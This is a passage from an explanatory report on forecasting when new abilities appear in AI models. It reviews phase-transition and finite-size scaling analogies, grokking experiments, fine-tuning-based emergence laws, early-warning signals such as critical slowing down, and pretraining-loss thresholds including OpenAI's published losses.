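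*The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron* (Shmalo, 2026) confirmed the older calculation by completing a proof, begun by other mathematicians, that the threshold is 0.83308. The estimate from small networks was 4.5% too low, nearly four times its stated error, even though the collapse had looked good.

Researchers made a similar mistake with random logic puzzles. In 3-SAT, each puzzle is a list of conditions on n true-or-false variables, and each condition involves three of them. Puzzles almost always have a solution when there are fewer than about 4.2 conditions per variable, and almost never when there are more. Researchers had fitted ν = 1.5 ± 0.1 to this transition, and lower values to versions with more variables per condition. David Wilson, in *On the critical exponents of random k-SAT*, proved that if the exponent exists, it is at least 2 in every version. A hundredfold increase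 in n would make the transition 22 times narrower if ν were 1.5, but at most 10 times narrower if ν is at least 2. *Theoretical analysis of optimization problems* (2008) attributes the low estimates to the small puzzles used in the original fits, which had only about 100 variables.

### What could play the part of L

A wider grid has more of the same material, but the equivalent in a neural network isn't obvious. Candidates include the network's width or depth, the number of training examples and the number of concepts in the data.

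Width and depth work well as measures of system size in a study of untrained networks. In *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks*, Tamai, Okubo and colleagues (2025) fed pairs of different inputs into networks with random weights. When the weights are small, the two signals become more alike at each layer until the network gives nearly the same output for every input. When the weights are large, the signals stay different. Once two signals are identical, they remain identical at every later layer, and physicists call this condition an absorbing state. The control parameter is the typical size of the weights, and its critical value is about 1.396 for the main type of network in the study.

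At that value, Tamai and colleagues measured the difference between the signals, ρ (1 minus their correlation), in networks 50 to 400 neurons wide, averaging over 10,000 runs. After l layers of width n, it followed

ρ = f(l/n)/n

so a network that is twice as wide and twice as deep ends with half the difference. They also tested convolutional networks, in which each neuron connects only to nearby ones. Here the curves collapsed with the exponents of directed percolation, a standard model of how liquid seeps through porous material in one direction. Tamai and colleagues took these exponents from physics instead of fitting them, although they did adjust the critical value to get a good collapse. This is strong evidence that artificial networks can share exponents with physical systems. But the networks had learned nothing, so the result concerns how signals travel through random weights and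 has no direct bearing on when a skill appears.

Pan, Aggarwal and Pixley (2026), in *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks*, used the number of training examples as the size. They trained networks to read handwritten digits, using 10,000 to 60,000 images, and then switched off a share of the neurons at random during testing. More training data reduced the loss when few neurons were off but increased it when many were off, and the loss curves for different amounts of data crossed when about 60% were off. This crossing located the threshold, which the accuracy curves couldn't do because accuracy fell too gradually.

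Pan and colleagues then tried two ways of rescaling the distance to the threshold. One multiplied it by a power of ln N, where N is the number of training images, as expected for an unusual kind of transition called a Berezinskii-Kosterlitz-Thouless transition. The other multiplied it by N^(1/ν), as in an ordinary continuous transition. The data collapsed about equally well in both cases, with misfits of 26.6 and 27.4, where 1 means the curves agree to within their error bars. When the researchers switched off more neurons during training, both misfits exceeded 100.

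The two formulas are hard to tell apart because N varied only sixfold. Over that range, each stretches the horizontal axis by about 25%. Between 10,000 and a billion images, they would stretch it 2.8-fold and 4.1-fold. Both fits put the threshold at nearly the same place, 0.60 and 0.61, so Pan and colleagues located it well but did not establish its universality class.

### Collapse without a threshold

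A scaling collapse doesn't prove that there is a phase transition. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters on images and on records of chess games. Each model got the amount of data that made the best use of its compute. They subtracted the lowest possible loss from each loss curve, then rescaled the curve so that both compute and the remaining loss equalled 1 at the end of training. The curves for all sizes coincided. When the learning rate fell to zero during training, the rescaled curves differed from one another less, over much of the run, than the unscaled curves of identical models trained with different random seeds.

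Ordinary scaling laws are enough to explain this. Suppose that the loss follows a formula like the Chinchilla law and, in suitable units, exceeds its lowest possible value by t^(−μ) + p^(−ν) after t tokens in a model with p parameters. (ν here is simply the exponent for parameters.) The best use of compute keeps the data term and the parameter term in a fixed ratio, r = ν/μ. After a fraction x of the training, the rescaled loss is then

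(r·x^(−μ) + 1)/(r + 1)

The number of parameters has dropped out of the formula, so every model follows the same curve, which has no abrupt changes. With r = 1 and μ = 0.5, for example, every model is 21% above its final value halfway through training.

The result is still useful for forecasting loss, because someone who knows the common curve and the lowest possible loss can estimate a large model's final loss from the first half of its run. A poor collapse can also reveal bad training settings. On the chess data, Qiu and colleagues increased training data too quickly with model size, and the curves separated clearly even though the scaling law became only slightly worse.

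Test scores can collapse for an even simpler reason, which is that each curve is rescaled with its own constants. *Phase-Transitional Scaling*, presented on the website of the AI conference NeurIPS, treats certain emergent abilities as phase transitions in which the score follows an S-curve, with a separate threshold T and sharpness γ for each ability. In tests on 12 abilities, the S-curve held up in 47 of 48 comparisons, and a collapse across different architectures accounted for 94% of the variation. But if every curve has its own T and γ, plotting the scores against z = γ(x − T), where x is the position on the original axis, turns any set of S-curves into 1/(1 + e^(−z)), whatever produced them. Twelve curves have 24 adjustable constants between them, while a physicist collapsing the magnetisation curves of 12 grids has to use the same three constants, Tc, β/ν and 1/ν, for all 12, which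 is a much harder test.

The same work reports that its S-curves predicted new data four times as accurately as power laws. Power laws are easy to beat if the data include a flat stretch followed by a jump, since a single power law can't fit both. More promisingly, the work also reports that the complexity of the data accounted for 89% of the variation in the threshold. If a forecaster can measure complexity before training a model, this relation could help predict where a new ability will appear, even if the comparison with phase transitions is wrong.

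### When size is also the control parameter

Physicists vary temperature and size separately, so they can compare the curves for different sizes. A plot of ability against the number of parameters has only one curve, because size is itself the control parameter. Suppose a forecaster has the scores of eight models and uses the number of parameters N in place of both L and T in the scaling formula. For almost any threshold and exponents, the eight models will have different positions on the rescaled horizontal axis, so the forecaster can draw a function f through all of them. No result could contradict the formula, because there is no second curve that f must also fit.

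The limit of infinite size is also hard to apply to AI models. A magnet can be made larger at a fixed temperature, and its transition gets sharper as it grows. But if size is the control parameter, making a model larger also changes the control parameter and eventually takes the model past the threshold. A jump at 13 billion parameters therefore can't be a transition that becomes sharp only at infinite size, unless some quantity other than the number of parameters tends to infinity.

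Some recent papers use the language of phase transitions without overcoming this problem. In *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model*, Sun and Haghighat (2025) generated text with six Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, at different sampling temperatures, which set how randomly a model picks its tokens. They calculated an "energy" from the vectors that represent the generated tokens. At a temperature of about 1.2, the text turned into nonsense and the energy stopped rising in all six models. At higher temperatures, the energy fell again in the three smaller models but stayed high in the three larger ones. Sun and Haghighat interpret this as a second transition, at about 7 billion parameters, above which models can recognise their own nonsense.

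The evidence for this second transition is thin. No model had between 3 and 7 billion parameters, so the change could have been gradual, and Sun and Haghighat didn't test whether the models could tell sense from nonsense. Their variants for mathematics and programming changed at the same size, but these came from the same model family. The first transition is better suited to finite-size scaling, because Sun and Haghighat varied sampling temperature and model size separately. They could have checked whether the change at temperature 1.2 became sharper in larger models or in longer texts, but reported only that it came at the same temperature.

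*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* tests only one model size, a 3.6-million-parameter model trained with five random seeds to write Shakespeare one character at a time. Word length, vocabulary and other measures changed together between steps 230 and 250. But these measures all depend on sorting strings of letters into correct and incorrect words, and a word counts as correct only if every letter is right. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, especially since the loss fell smoothly throughout. The paper leaves finite-size scaling to future work.

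*Latent Object Permanence* (2026) writes the scaling formula with the number of parameters as L and a separate control parameter, but only as a hypothesis. The models it studies range from 1.5 to about 30 billion parameters and come from several developers, so even if they followed a common curve, they wouldn't be different sizes of one system.

### Adding a second variable

Researchers can answer the main objection by varying the data or the task separately from the model. Lubana and colleagues do this in their percolation model by varying the number of properties in an artificial language. In the most thorough example, *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026), Bi, Zhang and colleagues trained transformers to add numbers modulo a prime p. They kept the architecture fixed and used p as the size and the share of all possible sums in the training data as the control parameter.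 They argue that changing a network's width, depth or number of parameters would make it a different kind of system, whereas changing p only enlarges the task.

The first set of runs used 50 networks for each combination of 13 primes p, from 53 to 251, and 10 shares of the possible sums used as training data. Curves of a Binder-type cumulant for different primes crossed where the training data contained about 39% of the sums. In a second set of runs, with primes up to 397 and more closely spaced shares, the curves crossed at 41.8%, and the spread of the crossings fell from 0.057 to 0.019. Near the threshold, the differences between networks with different random seeds grew with p, as they should at a real transition. A power law described this growth better than a simple formula that levels off.

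This is better evidence for a phase transition than a single steep curve, and the test could have failed at several points. It still has limits as a model for forecasting. Bi and colleagues couldn't extract reliable exponents because their largest prime was less than eight times the smallest. They also couldn't tell whether the transition was continuous or first-order. Training stopped after 40,000 steps at most, and grokking takes longer with less data, so the threshold may depend partly on the step limit. The quantity they tracked comes from the network's internal activity, which an outside observer can't see. They consider test accuracy unsuitable because it doesn't measure how the network has reorganised.

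*Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) also uses p as the size, but it tracks test accuracy, which can be measured without access to the network's internals. Across 350 runs, the accuracy curves for different p collapsed onto a single curve when plotted against rescaled training time. In *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (2026), one network learns to imitate another, and L is the size of the weight matrices. The paper reports that the Binder cumulants for different L cross at a critical learning rate.

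Only one of the grokking studies varies model size separately from a control parameter. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) compares models with 0.82, 19 and 85 million parameters at three strengths of weight decay, with ten seeds for each combination. According to the paper, three strengths are too few for a scaling collapse.

A proper test on small language models would take a modest amount of compute. Four model sizes, ten amounts of data on some skill and 20 random seeds make 800 runs. If each run trained 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens, the total would be about 10^21 FLOPs, or half of what Bhagia and colleagues used to train the largest model in their ladder. Models this small would have to be able to learn the skill, at least in an easy version.

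A forecaster could get useful results from such an experiment even if it revealed no phase transition. Suppose that models learn to add two-digit numbers at 10 million parameters, three-digit numbers at 30 million and four-digit numbers at 90 million. If the threshold keeps tripling with each digit, eight-digit addition will need about 7 billion parameters. This calculation uses no critical exponent and no theory of how the network adds. The prediction could fail if larger models learn a general method for carrying digits, because each additional digit would then require far fewer extra parameters. The rate at which a threshold moves can also differ from the theoretical prediction, as it did for one of the tasks in the percolation experiments. The approach also requires a task whose difficulty can be adjusted in measured steps. Addition can be made harder one digit at a time, but nobody has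 an equivalent scale for planning a research project or persuading a reader.

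## Signals that might appear before a jump

A forecaster can also move a threshold by fine-tuning a model, which means briefly training it on solved examples of one task. This can lift the model's score from chance to a useful level. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used this effect in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* to estimate where the threshold would lie for models that had not been fine-tuned. Their method changes the model's parameters, but the forecaster needs only the resulting scores. Another possible warning comes from ecology and climate science, where researchers look for changes in a system's fluctuations before it collapses.

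### The emergence law

Snell and colleagues measured scale by pretraining loss, L, and described a jump with a bent line:

score = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

The score stays at its floor, B, until the loss has fallen to the threshold, E. After that it rises with slope A. Fine-tuning on more examples raised E, which means that weaker models, with a higher loss, could cross the threshold. For D examples, the researchers fitted this "emergence law":

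E(D) = k × (ln D)^α + C

They fitted the constants in both formulas together, using the scores of many fine-tuned models. To predict the threshold without fine-tuning, they set D to the number of solved examples in an ordinary few-shot prompt. (They couldn't use D = 0, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.) If k = 0.01, α = 2 and C = 1.8, the threshold is at a loss of 2.28 after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples and 2.01 after 100, and the forecast for a five-example prompt is 1.83.

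Snell and colleagues used OpenLLaMA, an open family of language models. They fine-tuned six to nine checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter version, all with few-shot scores at or near chance, and checked the forecasts against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. They used three tests already described and CoLA, in which a model judges whether sentences are grammatical.

| Task | Predicted threshold (loss) | Actual threshold | 90% range of the forecast | Furthest successful forecast, in compute |
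|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 1.825 to 1.869 | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 1.813 to 2.003 | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 1.712 to 1.804 | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 1.781 to 1.843 | 1.9 times |

For the last column, the researchers withheld the later checkpoints and found the earliest point from which the forecast still worked. They then compared the compute used up to that point with the compute of the first model past the threshold.

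A forecast counted as successful if it missed the true threshold by no more than 0.1 in loss, which is a loose standard. In Meta's LLaMA 2 family, loss fell by 0.1 between the models with 13 and 34 billion parameters, which Meta trained on the same amount of text. At that scale, a forecast could be wrong by a factor of 2.6 in compute and still count as successful. The actual errors were smaller, but the true threshold fell outside the forecast's 90% range for both MMLU and CoLA.

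The forecasts also depended heavily on the data used to fit them. Snell and colleagues repeated the fit in 18 ways, each time leaving out some checkpoints or some amounts of fine-tuning data. The error was above 0.1 in 26 of the 72 resulting forecasts. GSM8K was the most reliable task, with errors that large in only two of its 18 forecasts. The forecast for CommonsenseQA, which had been almost perfect, missed by 0.985 when they dropped the last checkpoint.

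The method takes many short training runs. The researchers fine-tuned every checkpoint on the full training set and on two random subsets of each smaller size, a total of 78 runs for MMLU and 189 for CoLA. The most informative subsets often had only a few hundred examples. On MMLU and GSM8K, three well-spaced checkpoints were enough for an accurate forecast.

Snell and colleagues point out that a fourfold lead in compute is short compared with the thousandfold lead in OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast. But OpenAI extrapolated a success rate it could already measure in small models, while the emergence law starts from few-shot scores near chance.

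### Two uses of the law

In their first case study, Snell and colleagues tested whether the law could show which of two training datasets was better. They compared two versions of OpenLLaMA, which were trained on different mixtures of text. Using loss measured on C4, they predicted MMLU thresholds of 2.254 for the first version and 2.311 for the second. The actual values were 2.226 and 2.318, so they were right that the second version would start to improve at a higher loss, which they took as a sign of better data. That conclusion may depend on C4, because Lourie, Hu and Cho saw the order of two datasets reverse when they measured loss on computer code instead. A developer would also need to know how much compute each dataset takes to reach its threshold.

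The second case study used APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. LLaMA 2's 70-billion-parameter model solved only 0.16% of them, and the two smaller models solved 0.04%. After fine-tuning all three, Snell and colleagues predicted a threshold at a loss of 1.36, compared with 1.5 for the largest model. Using a scaling law fitted to four LLaMA 2 models, they estimated that a model would need about 325 billion parameters to reach that loss. The 90% range was roughly 250 to 500 billion, or 225 to 830 billion with another method of estimating uncertainty. Meta released no LLaMA 2 model larger than 70 billion parameters, so nobody could check the forecast.

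### Whether prompting follows the fine-tuning curve

The extrapolation treats putting five examples in a prompt as equivalent to fine-tuning on them. Snell and colleagues' own experiments suggest that the two work differently. Removing all five examples from the MMLU prompt or training a short artificial prefix to put before the question hardly moved the threshold. Fine-tuning moved it substantially, even when each parameter matrix could change only in the simplest possible way.

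The assumption about prompts makes little difference because the fitted curve is almost flat at small values of D. In the case above, using one example instead of five changes the forecast only from 1.83 to 1.80. The better reason to trust the method is that its forecasts were close on four tasks. Snell and colleagues don't know why it works. Fine-tuning might speed up a change that pretraining would eventually bring about, or it might reveal an ability that the model already has but doesn't use when prompted.

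The jump that Bhagia and colleagues saw on MMLU likely came from models learning to answer with letters. Fine-tuning may mainly teach this skill, and a few hundred examples could be enough. If so, the forecast's success on MMLU is weak evidence that the method would work for a skill that takes much longer to learn.

Fine-tuning requires a specific task and solved examples, so it can't reveal an ability that nobody has thought to test. Snell and colleagues expect fine-tuning to be less effective for tasks that combine many skills, such as acting as an autonomous agent. Van Adrichem and colleagues instead give weak models hints, which avoids the training runs but still requires a specific test.

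*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) lists the emergence law among earlier forecasting methods. But nobody appears to have published a replication on newer models, or a successful forecast of a jump before it happened.

### Why recovery slows near a tipping point

A lake can stay clear for years while pollution builds up, then quickly turn murky. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) argues that many systems that change this abruptly show similar warning signs, whatever they are made of. As a system nears certain kinds of threshold, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances, a pattern researchers call critical slowing down.

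A simple linear model shows what an observer would see. Let y be the system's distance from equilibrium and λ its recovery rate, so that dy/dt = −λy. After a time Δt, a fraction a = e^(−λΔt) of any disturbance remains. If a random shock of typical size σ arrives after each interval, then

y(next) = a × y(now) + σε

where ε is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation between successive values, called autocorrelation, is a. Once the fluctuations have settled, their variance V is the same before and after each step. This means that V = a²V + σ², and therefore

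V = σ²/(1 − a²)

As λ approaches zero, a approaches 1 and the variance grows without limit.

| Recovery rate × interval (λΔt) | Autocorrelation (a) | Variance, with σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 5.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 50.5 |

The recovery rate falls because the stable state moves closer to a point of no return. In one of Scheffer and colleagues' examples, a system follows dx/dt = c(x − p)(x − q), where p is the stable state and q, which is larger, is the point of no return. The recovery rate near p is c(q − p), which shrinks to zero as p and q meet. In their model of a harvested population, raising the maximum harvest rate from 1 to 2.6 increased the autocorrelation from 0.76 to 0.90 and the standard deviation from 0.016 to 0.091.

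Experiments with lasers and nerve cells have confirmed the slowing, and an analysis of eight abrupt climate changes in the distant past found that autocorrelation had risen before each one. Because the derivation uses only the recovery rate, an observer could in principle apply it without knowing the mechanism. Scheffer and colleagues say the moment of the transition is still hard to predict, because a random shock can trigger it before λ reaches zero.

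### Missed jumps and false alarms

Some jumps come without slowing. A large shock can knock a system out of a stable state that has lost no resilience, and a first-order transition such as boiling can start from a chance disturbance. In other systems the signals reverse. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Titus and Gelbaum, 2019) describes a stable state whose surroundings get narrower and steeper as conditions change. The system then recovers faster, so variance and autocorrelation fall even as a jump becomes more likely.

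Studying past collapses can also make the signals look more reliable than they are. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated an animal population that dies out if it falls below a critical size. They kept every parameter constant, so the population was not approaching a tipping point, but it still died out by chance in 266 of 1,000 runs. In many of these runs, variance and autocorrelation rose before the collapse. A population that dies out by chance has to suffer several losses in quick succession, which looks like slow recovery.

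A researcher who studied only systems that collapsed would conclude that the warning signals worked. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) notes that any large chance fluctuation can look like a warning, even if no collapse follows. Boettiger and Hastings recommend repeated experiments that include the runs without a collapse. AI researchers can do this more easily than ecologists, at least with small models.

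One of Scheffer and colleagues' examples is also now in doubt. They cited a rise in the variance of brain activity minutes before an epileptic seizure, but *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures* (2019) reports that the expected slowing was absent.

### What to measure in a training run

The theory describes a system that fluctuates around an equilibrium while conditions slowly change. A network in training has no fixed equilibrium, though it may behave as if it had one while its loss is flat. Finished models of different sizes don't form a time series, so a forecaster would have to measure the variation among models of each size and compare it across sizes.

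Variation between random seeds is easy to measure but may add little to a forecast. If each run either succeeds or fails, as in the addition experiments of Zhao, Qin and colleagues, the variance of the scores is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of runs that succeed. The variance rises about ninefold as p goes from 1% to 10%, but a forecaster could learn the same thing by counting the successful runs.

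Fluctuations between checkpoints are harder to interpret. While a score is at chance, most of its variation comes from lucky guesses, and this noise doesn't change as the threshold gets closer. Loss is a better signal, but developers usually lower the learning rate during training, and this alone can raise the autocorrelation, just as an approaching tipping point would. Near a minimum where the loss has curvature h, a step of ordinary gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies a small deviation by 1 − ηh. If ηh is 0.1, the autocorrelation is 0.90, and cutting the learning rate to a tenth raises it to 0.99. The variance falls at the same time because each random step is smaller, whereas near a tipping point it usually rises, so tracking both signals would give a forecaster some protection against this false alarm.

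Nobody appears to have tested whether rising variance or autocorrelation in a language model's loss or scores comes before a new ability. The closest test concerns loss spikes, in which a network suddenly gets worse. Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026), in *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, tried to predict spikes in small transformers that were learning modular addition. One of their rules used "roughness", the standard deviation of the step-to-step changes in the logarithm of the loss, divided by the standard deviation of the logarithm itself. The rule gave a warning when roughness was low. For a series without a trend,

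roughness = √(2(1 − a))

so low roughness is the same thing as high autocorrelation. The rule gave advance warning of all 23 spikes in new runs, at a cost of 2.44 false alarms per 10,000 training steps. Alarms at that rate would fall within the 500 steps before a given spike only about 12% of the time by chance, so the signal was real. It may not have come from slower recovery, however, because a steady trend in the loss also lowers roughness.

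Other experiments have looked for warnings of grokking. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (Tikeng Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) used early oscillations in the training loss to help predict whether a run would generalise, though not when. *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) disturbed the network with dropout, which switches off random neurons, and found that the resulting variance in test accuracy rose before grokking, much as the theory of tipping points would suggest. This evidence comes from only one minimal model of modular arithmetic.

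Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, disturbed networks by briefly changing the weight decay during training. In one run, test accuracy reached 95% at about epoch 9,600 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Disturbances before about epoch 5,000 had no consistent effect on this timing. After about epoch 5,500, briefly increasing the weight decay made the network generalise sooner, and larger increases had a larger effect. Test accuracy was still at chance then, so the network had changed in a way that test accuracy didn't reflect. But Lin and Wang could detect this change only by training every disturbed copy until it generalised, which is too late for a forecast.

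Slowing can also appear when researchers vary a network's size. *Glassy dynamics near the interpolation transition in deep recurrent networks* (2024) reports that small networks trained on chorales took longer to reach a given loss as their width shrank toward a critical value. The inverse of the training time fell almost linearly with width. If a network 40 neurons wide took 1,000 steps and one 30 wide took 2,000, for example, the line would reach zero at a width of 20. This method needs networks wide enough to reach the loss, so a forecaster who has only models below the threshold has no training times to extrapolate.

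### Forecasts tested on runs that never jump

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tested warnings as Boettiger and Hastings recommend, by including runs in which the ability could not appear. The main experiment used 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seed. Each learned to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text, and the jump came between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

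Howe compared a warning based on training loss with one based on an attention head that looks at the previous token, which a network needs before it can copy sequences in this way. Both predicted the order in which the runs would jump almost perfectly. But the attention head gave a median of 975 steps' notice, while the loss gave only 50, even with the best possible threshold chosen in hindsight. The slight improvement in copying before the jump was almost uncorrelated with the jump's timing (rank correlation −0.03).

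The attention signal also worked when Howe fixed the rule in advance and applied it to new runs. It predicted the jump within a 300-step window in 10 of 10 runs with a wider network and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language. But in a language where attending to the previous token was useful for another reason, it gave a false alarm in all ten runs in which the network could not learn to copy. The false alarms disappeared when the rule also required some improvement in copying.

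Several other internal signals have not passed such a test. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, measured how much the order in which a network learns from two batches of examples affects the result. This effect grew before grokking in 26 of 27 runs. But Xu concedes in an earlier paper, *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), that such measures could not predict which arithmetic tasks a network would grok. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, found that a network's internal activity became concentrated in fewer directions before grokking in all ten of their runs, but the same change occurred in networks of a simpler design that never grokked. One of Howe's own signals had seemed to predict grokking 34,200 steps ahead, but in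 new runs it also appeared in networks that never generalised.

Howe's loss rule was a simple threshold, so these experiments don't show whether variance or autocorrelation would have given earlier warning. An outside observer who knew that earlier seeds had jumped between steps 5,650 and 7,400 could have predicted roughly the same range for a new seed before its training began. That range is about six times as wide as Howe's 300-step window, but predicting it requires no access to the network. The prediction does require earlier runs with the same settings that have already jumped, which a developer training its largest model yet doesn't have.

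## Whether pretraining loss marks where new abilities appear

Earlier runs can't show when a developer's largest model yet will suddenly gain an ability, because no model of that size has done so before. Plotting abilities against pretraining loss partly solves this problem, since a small model trained for a long time can reach the same loss as a large one trained briefly. If abilities depend on loss alone, the large model will gain the ability at the same loss as the small one did. In November 2026, OpenAI went further and forecast new abilities at a loss that none of its published models had reached.

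### Twelve tests plotted against loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models of different sizes at equal loss. The researchers trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each. All three had the same architecture, tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and training text, which was four parts English to one part Chinese. About every 43 billion tokens, the researchers tested a checkpoint on 12 datasets, six in each language. The tasks included quiz questions, reading comprehension, school exams and math word problems.

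On each of the twelve tests, all three model sizes followed the same curve of score against pretraining loss. Scores on eight tests improved steadily from the start. On the other four (MMLU, GSM8K and a Chinese counterpart of each), all three models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then improved gradually. The linear correlation between loss and score ranged from −0.96 to −0.99 on the first eight tests and from −0.83 to −0.90 on the other four.

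A checkpoint isn't the same as a finished model, so Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models from scratch. These had 300 million to 6 billion parameters and trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens, each with a learning-rate schedule set for its token count. Their final scores also fell largely on common curves. All 28 models scored close to chance on the four late-starting tests. None can have used more than 1.8 × 10^22 FLOPs in training, so these scores are consistent with the range in which Wei and colleagues had placed the rise on MMLU.

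Du and colleagues also checked models they had not trained, reading losses and scores off the published plots for Meta's first LLaMA family. On six tests, models from 7 to 65 billion parameters followed a common trend of score against loss, except that the largest did worse than smaller ones with the same loss during the first tenth of its training. Du and colleagues suspect that Meta had smoothed the plotted curves, which would distort the early points most.

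### What happens at a loss of 2.2

All-or-nothing scoring can't explain the whole pattern. When Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, C-Eval, by the probability of the correct option and by the Brier score, performance still began to improve at about the same pretraining loss.

The Brier score did fall before the threshold, which might look like early progress. Here it is the sum of the squared errors over all four options. A model that knows nothing and gives each option 25% scores

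(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

A model that knows nothing but is confident does worse. If it gives one option 70% and the others 10% each, it averages 1.02 when all four are equally likely to be correct. It can therefore improve its score to 0.75 just by becoming less confident. Above a loss of 2.2, the models never did better than 0.75.

Du and colleagues made this check only for the two multiple-choice exams. They scored the word problems by exact match, so repeated sampling might have revealed earlier progress there.

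It is odd that four such different tests share a threshold. The two exams might share one because the models were learning to answer with letters, as in the training runs of Bhagia and colleagues. That wouldn't explain the word problems, which don't need letters, and the models improved from the start on RACE, a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format. Du and colleagues suggest that the four tests are harder than the rest. The agreement may also be a coincidence of this training mixture, since the scores of the OpenLLaMA models that Snell and colleagues studied began to rise at different losses, 1.81 on MMLU and 1.98 on GSM8K.

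From these results Du and colleagues proposed a new definition. An ability is emergent if models with a higher pretraining loss lack it and models with a lower one have it. As a formula, with chance performance set to zero,

score = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where η is the threshold and f rises as the loss L falls. This explains why the same ability seemed to need very different model sizes. LLaMA's 13-billion-parameter version beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less training compute, partly because it had more training tokens and cleaner data.

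The definition also turns a threshold in loss into a threshold in size. For a fixed amount of data, loss follows L = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, so a model crosses the threshold at

N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

Small errors change the required number of parameters more when the threshold η is closer to the lowest possible loss, L∞. If L∞ is 1.82 and α is 0.35, close to the values in the corrected Chinchilla fit, lowering η from 2.2 to 2.1 multiplies the required number of parameters by 2.4.

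Once one model has crossed the loss threshold for an ability, a developer can use that loss to estimate where every other model with the same data and design will gain the ability. A scaling law then gives the size or compute needed to reach that loss. This method doesn't help predict thresholds at losses that no model has yet reached. Du and colleagues write that emergent abilities can't be predicted by extrapolating from models with a higher loss, and that there may be no new thresholds at larger scales.

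### OpenAI's losses and the abilities that came with them

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that modern AI techniques mostly use the intelligence that comes from training a good compressor. Predicting text and compressing it are equivalent, because an ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a token the model gave probability p. With a loss of 0.76, the text could therefore be compressed to 0.76/ln 2, or about 1.1, bits per token.

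The table combines Pachocki's account with the loss figures in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

| Loss | Perplexity | Bits per token | Model or abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 1.43 | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | 1.31 | GPT-4 |
| below 0.8 | below 2.23 | below 1.15 | transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 1.10 | groundbreaking results in mathematics, including solutions to open problems |
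| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 0.98 to 1.01 | further transformative abilities, not named |

Only the last row is a forecast. Pachocki matched the other losses to abilities after the models existed, and the matches are imprecise. If one model at 0.91 can't solve open problems and another at 0.76 can, the threshold could be anywhere in between. OpenAI's later models also had more training after pretraining than its earlier ones, so the lower loss may not explain the new abilities.

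The forecast answers two of the five questions that a prediction of a jump might address. It predicts that new abilities will appear within a narrow range of loss, but not how steeply performance will rise, how high it will go, or which abilities will appear. Not specifying the abilities makes the forecast hard to test, because researchers will surely find something new that a model with a loss of 0.69 can do, and "transformative" is vague enough to cover most of it. A testable version would specify a task, a success rate, and the training that follows pretraining.

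Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, responded that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would fall where on OpenAI's chart (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Outsiders could not have made such a prediction, because OpenAI had kept most of these losses secret. Its own staff came closer in 2023, when they forecast GPT-4's loss and coding results, but they extrapolated the coding results from small models that already had some success. Nobody appears to have published a prediction of the loss required to solve open problems in mathematics, so Yudkowsky seems to be right about the abilities that mattered most in 2026.

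### Why 0.76 and 2.2 don't belong on one scale

Du and colleagues measured loss on a mixture of English and Chinese text, while OpenAI measured it on its own computer code, where repeated names and fixed syntax make the next token easier to guess. GPT-3.5's loss of 0.99 therefore doesn't show that it was far beyond the threshold of 2.2 for school word problems.

OpenAI has a good reason for using its own code. The notes *GPT 4.5* quote its staff explaining that any public text may resemble the training data, in which case a model that memorises better will seem more intelligent. They know that their internal code "is not out there". But because the code is private, nobody else can repeat the measurement.

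Tokenizers also affect the average loss per token. Suppose a model's losses on a piece of code add up to 760 over 1,000 tokens, an average of 0.76. If another tokenizer cuts the same code into 900 longer tokens and the total loss stays the same, the average rises to 0.84. More than half of the improvement since GPT-4 would disappear from the chart, though the model predicts the code equally well. Measuring loss in bits per byte avoids this problem. Du and colleagues similarly recommend testing all models on one public text and correcting for the tokenizer.

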